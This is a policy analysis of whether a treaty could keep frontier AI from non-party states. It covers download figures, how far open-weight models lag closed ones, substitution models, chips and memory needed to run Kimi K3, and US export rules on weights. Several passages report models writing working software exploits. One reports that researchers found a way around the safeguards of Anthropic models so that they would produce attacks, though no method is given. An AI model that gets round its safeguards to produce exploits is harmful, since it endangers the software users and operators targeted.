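Weights cross borders easily. Qwen's downloads on Hugging Face in 2026 average at least nine million a day. But most downloads are of models far from the frontier. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Across all of Hugging Face, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights. Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a model that fits on a phone does not give a government the abilities of the best closed models.

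A denial that covered only the most capable models would therefore not affect most of these downloads. Students and small companies could keep downloading small versions of Qwen, and SEA-LION could probably keep using models of around 30 billion weights. The billions of downloads overstate how much a treaty would disrupt, because most are of models it would have no reason to restrict.

A treaty's supporters can take little comfort from the same figures, because a government needs only one copy of a capable model. Kimi K3's 2.45 million downloads are far fewer than Qwen's total, but the parties can infer almost nothing from that about how much capability they are still withholding.

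Uptake is more informative about how outsiders might respond. A state stays out of a treaty more readily if it already has software, trained staff and local versions built around models it can keep. Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that restrictions encourage such uptake. They counted how often developers on GitHub made their own copies ("forks") of projects related to language models. Around major US policy decisions, above all export controls on chips, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per China-linked project and 0.012 per US-linked project. The increases are small, and their timing alone can't prove that the controls caused them. But if refusing to supply models to outsiders had a similar effect, it would push them further towards models that the refusal did not cover.

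## How long does a denial last, and whom does it delay?

A denial keeps a capability from non-parties only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. If nobody limits releases, the denial lasts about as long as the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Estimates made in 2026 put this lag at two to ten months, depending on the models and tests compared.

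### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before the publication of a model's weights a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

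Outsiders waited 64 days for that level of capability. By 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The second number grows by one every day until a better one appears.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If a treaty had stopped only American firms from publishing, outsiders would have lost nothing by this measure, because they could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the treaty had stopped only Chinese firms, the best model available to outsiders would have been about six months behind instead of three, unless a third country had a better one.

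Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. In June 2026, Dborin drew a trend line through a related index from Artificial Analysis and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). But when Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for 3 December 2026, 93 days, fits the flat line much better.

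Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the underlying results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient test. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher best estimate, the average lag rises to six months.

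The gap in index points suggests that the stricter figure is more accurate. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months.

Developers can also tune their models to tests that anyone can see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, and found open-weight models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A state deciding whether to rely on a downloaded model needs to know how it performs on tasks its developer didn't prepare it for, so the longer estimate probably deserves more weight than it gets in the headline figures.

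Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) took another approach and compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones did. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

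### Why cyber security shows a longer lag

In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rated the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe these as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they were counting back from October, the gap includes the time since GLM-5.3's release, as with Raschka's 93 days.

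The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared release dates instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI found that the older GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, depending on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

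AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. Even so, the open-weight models did worst at long attacks that need no human help, which are the attacks that would matter most for a treaty. The lag was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

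Dborin noticed that much of the models' overall improvement came from coding, so a general index can show a small gap while the models lag further behind in other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

All of these methods measure the lag only for capabilities that an open-weight model has already reached. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3 also failed to match the best closed models in the V8 browser test. A denial might therefore hold back a breakthrough of this kind for longer than the average lag suggests.

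An older capability can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

### Cheaper models and distillation

A developer that follows the leader often needs much less computing power to reach the same level. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, while training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 less than six months later. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even if training GPT-5 took half as many operations as estimated, firms that could not have afforded to train it could afford to train Kimi K2.5.

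The cost of running models is falling too. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any other transformative technology ever did. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. If that rate held for the Firefox attacks, one that cost $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year. Some open-weight models are already cheap to run. In AISI's comparison, one long run on its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

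Lower running costs let more people use a model soon after it is published, but they do not make anyone publish it sooner. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's ability. An outsider sends many questions to a closed model, saves the answers and uses them as training examples. This requires access to the hosted model but not its weights, so a rule that covers only weights does not prevent it. With an open-weight model, no provider can cut off the outsider's access. DeepSeek published six smaller distilled models alongside R1.

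A developer can distill a better model only once that model is available to query, so distillation shortens a lead without putting the follower ahead. Distillation is also only part of the reason followers keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls Z.ai's own skill the simplest explanation for its results and traces the company's work on the GLM models back to March 2021. Such a company could still publish strong models even under a perfect ban on distillation.

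### Whom withholding delays

An average lag obscures differences among outsiders. An intelligence service may be able to steal a model, while a small hospital has to wait for someone to publish one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, with dispersed defenders, such as software maintainers. When a developer withholds an AI model, both groups look for an adequate substitute. They may develop, steal or distil one, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign firm to publish one.

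Each group has a substitution rate, λ, which is its chance of finding a substitute per unit of time. Commey assumes the rate is constant, so a group that has already waited a year is no closer to success than one that has just started. The average wait is then 1/λ. Commey's rates are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so their average waits are about 12.6 and 17 months.

The effect of releasing the model follows from these rates. Divide t years into n short intervals, in each of which the group has a chance λt/n of finding a substitute. Its chance of failing every time is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. Under withholding, the group therefore has access by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to 1. If the model is worth q to the group, release adds

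q × [1 − (1 − e^(−λt))] = q·e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at time t.

Suppose first that the model is equally useful to both groups. After one year of withholding, 61% of adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Release would raise access by about 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. After two years, the gains would be 15 and 25 points. The group with fewer alternatives, here the defenders, therefore loses more from withholding.

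In Commey's own baseline, however, usefulness (q) is higher for adversaries (1.10) than for defenders (0.95). Release then adds more to adversaries' capability for roughly the first seven months and more to defenders' after that. Seven months is about the lag that several researchers have measured in cyber security. Using the same numbers, someone who wants to get through the next few months safely could therefore favour withholding, while someone planning for two years ahead could favour release.

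Release can also help adversaries more than defenders from the start. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so after a year release adds almost four times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'.

A third group, opportunistic attackers, has little money or skill and almost no chance of finding a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full value of the model. Withholding works best against this group, even if it barely slows a foreign intelligence service.

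### When release does more good than control

The faster adversaries can find a substitute for a model, the weaker the case for controlling it, because they do more of their damage whatever the developer decides. Commey's simplest calculation uses a discount rate, ρ, which counts harm for less the later it happens. If sophisticated adversaries have to find a substitute at rate λ, they still do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the total discounted harm they would do if they had the model from today. With Commey's rates of λ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.35, the share is 73%, so control prevents only 27%.

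Now let B be the net value of everything else that release changes, meaning the gains to defenders and other users minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. Release is better when B is greater than the harm that control would prevent. After some rearrangement, Commey's threshold is

λ* = ρ × (H/B − 1).

If H were 100 and B were 50, the threshold would be 0.35 a year, well below the adversaries' 0.95, so release would be better. If B were 20, the threshold would be 1.4 a year, so control would be better. Regardless of the adversaries' speed, release is unjustified when B is zero or negative and better when B is at least as large as H.

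Commey then compared four policies in a fuller version of the model, where a large gap between adversaries and defenders does disproportionate harm. Controlled access keeps the weights with the developer. A defender-first window gives selected defenders an early copy and publishes the weights later. The other two policies publish the weights at once, one with safeguards that skilled users can remove and the other with hardly any restrictions. Commey scored each policy on the baseline numbers (higher is better), then varied thirteen inputs together, in 2,048 combinations, and counted how often each policy came out best.

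| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The window's narrow lead in the baseline depends on how quickly the selected defenders act. An early copy gives them a head start only if they are protected before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. With the baseline numbers, this happens about 72% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time. The best baseline window lasted 1.72 years, but Commey had capped the length at two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

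The shares in the table depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded open weights. Its share also rose from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse did the least harm to 38.2% where it did the most. The adversaries' speed had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% to 12.9% as they got faster.

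These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey chose the inputs for illustration and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, the first of which is the time sophisticated actors need to get a substitute. A government could use the model to decide what to find out before it withholds anything, but not to settle the wider question of benefits and harms.

### From adversaries to non-parties

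Commey's paper is about groups of users, so applying it to non-party states extends its argument. A non-party state contains all three groups, since it has spies, hospitals and petty criminals. But states also differ in how quickly they can replace a model they are denied. A state with capable AI firms, an intelligence service and money for intermediaries has a high substitution rate, while a poor state without them may have only the models that others publish.

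If more capable states found substitutes at an invented rate of 2 a year and less capable states at 0.5 a year, 86% of the more capable states would have a substitute after a year, against 39% of the less capable ones. The denial would then cause the longest delays for the states least able to build anything dangerous, and put the most pressure to join on them. It would have little effect on the states whose membership matters most.

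Publication also violates Commey's assumption that the groups find substitutes independently. When Moonshot AI publishes a model, every state can download it on the same day. Strong states differ from weak ones in their access to private routes, such as theft and distillation, and in their ability to run the models they download.

### How much delay wider membership buys

Parties can lengthen everyone's wait by bringing more publishers under a release limit. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that open-weight models good enough for some purpose appear at a rate of 2 a year. If the parties' firms account for 1.5 of that rate and stop publishing, 0.5 remains. The average wait is

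12 months ÷ (total rate − rate removed),

so it rises from 6 months to 24. The chance that outsiders have an adequate model within a year falls from 86% to 39%.

These models have not been released yet and will come out at different times, so removing some publishers delays access even if others remain. Most of that delay comes from the last publishers to join. Lowering the release rate from 2 a year to 1.7 adds about one month to the average wait, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 36 months.

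A limit delays a state less if the state has private routes to a model, such as theft and distillation. Commey adds up the rates of separate routes. If the private routes add a rate of 1 a year, the limit raises the state's average wait from 4 months to 8. For a state without those routes, the average wait would rise from 6 months to 24.

The calculation assumes that each developer publishes at a constant rate and that no developer affects another's rate. In practice, outside developers build on the parties' releases by training derivative models from the published weights, distilling the released models and copying the methods their makers describe, as many Chinese laboratories did with Llama. If losing the parties' releases cut the outsiders' rate from 0.5 to 0.25 a year, the average wait would be 48 months instead of 24. But outside developers might also publish faster once the states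 that were denied models turned to them. If their rate doubled to 1 a year, the average wait would be 12 months.

Because training costs are falling, the rate at which outsiders obtain an adequate model is unlikely to stay constant over a wait this long. At a steady rate of 0.5 a year, they have an even chance of having one after about 17 months. If the rate started at 0.5 and doubled every year as training got cheaper, the wait for an even chance would be about 12 months.

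## What can a state do with downloaded weights if it cannot buy the chips?

Weights are useless without computers to run them, and a treaty's parties might still control the computers. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, the United States has barred exports of Nvidia's most capable chips to China since 2022. Proposals by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues would restrict chip sales to non-parties generally. A supporter of the treaty could argue that if such restrictions worked, it would hardly matter that outsiders can download Kimi K3.

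How many chips a non-party needs depends on what it wants to do with the model. Running a model for an office takes one or two machines, but running it for a whole country or training a better one can take thousands of chips.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, its owner normally loads all the weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips. The minimum is

number of cards = weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory per card,

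rounded up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes, or 35 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory, the size of Nvidia's older H100. At half a byte they would fill 1.4 terabytes, or 18 cards.

Moonshot AI released most of the model at half a byte (four bits) per weight, but the files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, so the true minimum is 20 cards. The files are larger than four bits per weight would imply because some weights are stored at higher precision and the four-bit weights need extra data. Most of the weights sit in blocks called experts, 896 to a layer, of which the model uses only 16 for each token. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) explain in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that only the experts are in four-bit form. By their figures, the experts take about 1,370 gigabytes, and about 55 billion other weights take two bytes each,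 or 110 gigabytes. The experts also need a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At one byte each, these factors add about 86 gigabytes.

The 35-card figure has little practical relevance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says that the later stages of training took the four-bit format into account, so users do not have to compress the model themselves and accept the resulting errors.

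A running model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own MI355X chips. The setup in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 of the still older H200s for a single copy. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently, but a ministry with 30 users could manage with fewer.

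### A model for one office

Renting eight B300s costs between $18 and $24 an hour at the prices in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*. The cloud company Lambda tested K3 on 16 B200s and served 32 requests at once, each at about nine tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but slow for an agent working through a long programming task.

A state that can't get even this much hardware can compress the model further. In Unsloth's tests, its smallest version, at 594 gigabytes, picked the same next token as the full model 79% of the time, and its 861-gigabyte version did so 90% of the time. These percentages don't directly measure success on real tasks, since a different word may do equally well, but errors could add up over a task of many thousands of steps. Qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes two compressed versions that run on one machine with eight H100s and two terabytes of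 ordinary memory.

A state can even run a model without data-centre chips. MindStudio describes a compressed K3 running on four Mac Studios, Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The cluster generated about 15 tokens a second and took about four hours to build a web application. That is too slow for a public service, but a 10,000-token answer would take only about 11 minutes.

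Older and smaller models need even less. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists the trillion-weight model at 610 gigabytes and a compressed version at 350 gigabytes. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model that Singapore adapted would take 32 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte card.

Chip controls are a poor way to prevent use on this scale. They would have to stop almost every shipment, including second-hand ones, and would not affect machines already in the country. Those machines also become more useful as better models are released. According to the cloud company Spheron, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up the same 1.56 terabytes and also runs on one machine with eight B300s. Anyone who had bought such a machine for K3 could run the better model without buying more chips.

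### A model for a nation, or for an army of agents

One copy of the weights can serve many users, but every token requires computation. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, with roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so each token takes about 208 billion operations.

On a test that imitates programming agents, SemiAnalysis measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300, counting text the model reads as well as text it writes. That comes to about 526 million tokens a day. Suppose a government wants 10,000 agents working around the clock, each handling 100 million tokens a day (an invented figure, though agents do reread long files constantly). It would need

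10,000 × 100 million ÷ 526 million ≈ 1,900 chips.

The agents would cost $100,000 a day at SemiAnalysis's lowest price of ten cents per million tokens. One machine with eight B300s would support about 42 of the agents.

The estimate of 1,900 chips is close to a best case. Lambda's 16 B200s handled about 93 tokens a second per chip, and at that rate the same agents would need around 124,000 chips. The two tests used different chips and settings, and agents' repeated reading takes little compute when the system can reuse earlier work, so much of the gap probably isn't due to chip quality. But a state with older hardware and less experienced engineers should expect to need far more than 1,900.

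Three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand was approaching the limit of its capacity (Liu and Zhang 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*). Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connected the pause to China's difficulties with AI chips. Any company can underestimate demand for a new product, so the episode is weak evidence about export controls. It does show that having a model's weights does not guarantee, even for its developer, the capacity to serve everyone who wants to use it.

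### Adapting the model

A state may want to train K3 further so that it works better in the state's own language or is better at finding flaws in software. On the day the weights came out, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced open software for this training.

Feng and Bertoncini trained K3 to be a better coding agent by having one copy of the model attempt tasks while another adjusted the weights according to the results. Their company, Applied Compute, sells this kind of training. In 50 rounds, which took less than a day, K3 reached the level that a model with about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach.

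They do not give the number of chips or the price, but a rough minimum can be estimated from their description. During training, the weights take two bytes each, or 5.6 terabytes, which fills 21 B300s at the 270 gigabytes per chip that they cite. The copy attempting the tasks can fit on eight more. Those 29 chips require four machines, which would cost about $2,300 a day at SemiAnalysis' highest rental price. The real job surely needed more chips, because training also produces a lot of intermediate data that has to be stored. But even ten times as many would cost only $23,000 a day.

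Full training of this kind also needs more hardware than other ways of adapting a model. Lighter methods leave the published weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, so they need little more memory than running the model does. As with office use, denying a state chips might therefore make adaptation slow or awkward, but would seldom prevent it.

### Training a successor

Training a model from scratch takes about six operations per active weight for every token of training text. InfoQ (2025) gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which works out at 3 × 10^24 operations. If K3 learned from the same number of tokens, its training took

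6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations,

and with twice the text it took twice that. An H100 manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so the lower figure would occupy 2,800 of them for 100 days. The final run is not the whole bill either. Developers also need chips for experiments, which Epoch AI counts separately when it estimates spending at Z.ai and its Chinese competitor MiniMax.

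A model like that would only match K3. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which is more than a year old, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. That would require about 19,000 H100s for the same 100 days. A state can save some of this effort by starting from the published weights, but then it depends on whoever publishes the next set.

Most states could not acquire this many chips if others were determined to deny them. China is the obvious exception, since Moonshot AI trained K3 there despite the American controls. The company says K3's design uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. Chip controls slow a country with strong developers, but how much depends partly on how quickly those developers learn to use chips more efficiently.

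### Does danger require scale?

Cheung and Wang (2026) interviewed a senior engineer at Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. The engineer thought that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to deploy such a model at a scale that would threaten China's national security. In the engineer's view, only the United States has enough computing power, and it already has stronger models.

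The engineer works for a company that publishes its weights, and was talking about threats to China. Treaty negotiators would have to consider other threats too, including attacks on countries much weaker than China. But the engineer's point about scale is sound, as Moonshot AI's capacity problems suggest. A small state that owns three machines cannot use K3 to run tens of thousands of agents.

Some serious harms do not require scale, and the argument does not hold for them. GLM-5.3, Zhipu's own model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, enough to rent eight B300s for less than two days. A group seeking help with one dangerous step in a biology laboratory might need only a few long answers, which four desktop computers could produce in an afternoon. For such purposes, the model's quality matters much more than the number of copies running, and chip controls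 do not affect the quality of a model that someone else has already trained.

Costs are also falling, by a factor of 13 a year in Epoch AI's estimate. If the whole decline came from needing fewer chips, work that takes 1,900 chips today would take about 150 next year. But some of it comes from cheaper hardware, which a state denied chips can't buy, so its savings would be smaller.

A state can also rent chips it is not allowed to import. If the treaty banned only shipments, a non-party's intelligence service could still rent a machine in a party's data centre, perhaps through a front company. The parties could forbid their cloud companies to serve such customers and require them to check identities. They could also have a rented machine switched off, which they cannot do with downloaded weights. Small users would be harder to catch than large ones, because an order for eight chips over a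 weekend would not stand out the way an order for 2,000 chips for a year would.

Chinese chips are the more durable alternative. vLLM Ascend's guide *Kimi-K3* describes how to run the model on four Huawei machines with a total of 64 logical processors. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) describes a commercial service that runs DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models on a cluster of 384 Huawei chips. So the software works, and the constraint is the number and quality of the chips Huawei can make.

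AKE Group puts Huawei's Ascend chips at about 60% of an H100's performance in running models. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Liang may have had a newer Nvidia chip in mind, which would explain most of the difference between the two chip estimates. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum writes that Huawei can still produce only a fraction of the advanced chips that American plants can. Rostoum expects chip restrictions to hold China back for a handful of years, after which it will make its own. While supplies are short, Chinese firms will probably take most of what Huawei makes, leaving little for other non-parties. If China joined the treaty, its chips would also be denied to non-parties.

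For the next few years, denying chips to non-parties can still prevent most of them from running a national AI service at the level of the best open-weight models, deploying large numbers of agents, or training a competitive successor. But it cannot prevent them from getting expert advice from a downloaded model, running a few capable agents, or adapting the model to a particular purpose, and these include some of the abilities that would most worry the parties.

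A shortage of chips could influence a state's decision to join the treaty. In the earlier invented example, a state stayed out because an open-weight model gave it 70 of the 100 that frontier access was worth, and the burden of compliance was 40. If it had chips for only a few offices, the same model might be worth 30. Staying out would then lose it 70, which is more than the burden of compliance, so it would join. A state with its own chip industry would still get close to 70, and it is also the state most likely to train and publish the next model.

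## How have United States export rules treated published weights?

A government that wants to stop its firms from supplying models to non-parties would probably start with its export rules, which it already uses to license sales of sensitive goods and know-how. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The department has applied these regulations to advanced AI models twice, through a general rule on weights in January 2025 and a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Neither measure covered weights that a developer had already published.

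### The exclusion for published technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover software and technical information as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled file abroad can require an export licence. But *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that "published" software and technology are not subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 defines material as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and gives examples that include public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit.

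The exclusion for published material helps a developer more than an ordinary licence exception would. Under an exception, the exporter doesn't have to apply for a licence, often on conditions, but the item stays within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Published material is outside that jurisdiction, so a developer that posts weights doesn't have to check downloaders against the bureau's lists of forbidden customers and uses.

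The exclusion makes sense for ordinary science. A physicist can publish a paper without applying for permission to send it to every country, and a licence would achieve little once anyone can read the paper. For model weights, the odd result is that a firm might need a licence to send a file to one university in Kenya but not to post the same file for the whole world.

Another law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, notes that whether an open-weight model counts as published depends on its licence terms. If the licence forbids downloaders from sharing the files, BIS could argue that the weights are not legally published, even if millions of people have them.

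### What the Diffusion rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, rationed advanced chips and created a new control on weights. A firm needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest. It also claimed authority over closed weights that foreign firms trained on chips made with American technology.

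BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been useless. According to WilmerHale, the bureau believed that no existing model met the threshold. GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months later, would also have been exempt if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right.

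BIS placed no new restrictions on hosted access. It wanted foreign customers to keep using the best American models through apps and APIs while the weights stayed in secure places.

The control did not cover published weights, whatever their training compute. BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. In effect, the threshold was

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N,

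where N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks.

Suppose three American firms hold closed models trained with 1.2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. At first, all three need licences to send their weights abroad. Then a company publishes a model whose performance would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26, and only the third firm still needs a licence under this control.

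The exemption did not depend on the publisher's nationality, so a release from Hangzhou could have freed weaker closed American models for export. BIS reasoned that nobody planning to misuse AI would bother to divert a closed model when a stronger one was available to everyone. It thus wrote into law the point that refusing to supply closed models withholds only their advantage over the best published model.

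The same release would have helped firms that build on published weights. A company could train such weights further, keep the result closed and export it without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. With N at 3 × 10^26, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10^25 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-5's training.

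N would have been hard to determine, because developers differ so much in efficiency. Kimi K3's training may have taken only about 10^25 operations. If N meant the least that any developer needs for a model of that quality, it would have been no more than 10^25 on that estimate, and the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. If N meant what a typical developer needs, the threshold might have risen well above 10^26. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reads the rule as referring to the minimum. But BIS also said that it would free closed models from control if they were less powerful than the best published model, and a threshold based on the most efficient developer would not always do that. BIS left these judgements to the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

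### Why Commerce spared published weights

BIS gave two main reasons for not controlling published weights. First, published models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. Second, it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the safety of published models and work on defences against cyberattacks, governments could test the models, and small companies had used open-weight models to build many of the leading translation applications. BIS promised to keep watching for greater risks.

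The first reason depends on the lag, and it weakens whenever open-weight models gain an ability that worries governments. The second doesn't weaken in the same way, but it is a judgement about a balance that BIS did not claim would hold for every future model.

The security conditions for closed weights show how large the exemption for published weights was. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), data centres that stored controlled weights abroad could have no windows in their server areas and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm. They also had to limit how fast data could leave the machines that held the weights. Under the last condition, however, none of this prevented the intentional publication of weights. Gomes calls this combination a paradox, since the controls covered a narrow class of closed models and left most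 open development alone.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither objection concerned published weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the outcome more cautiously, as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, companies never had to comply, so nobody found out how the moving threshold would have worked.

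### The June 2026 directive

Thirteen months later the department acted against a single company, Anthropic, which had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). According to Mayer Brown, an American company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users who bypassed the safeguards could have the models find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

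On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic then needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly identify its foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

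A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and users began to regain access on 1 July.

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But Cody also reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Officials had imposed the restriction because users could bypass the earlier safeguards, so the department may have lifted it because the additional ones addressed that concern.

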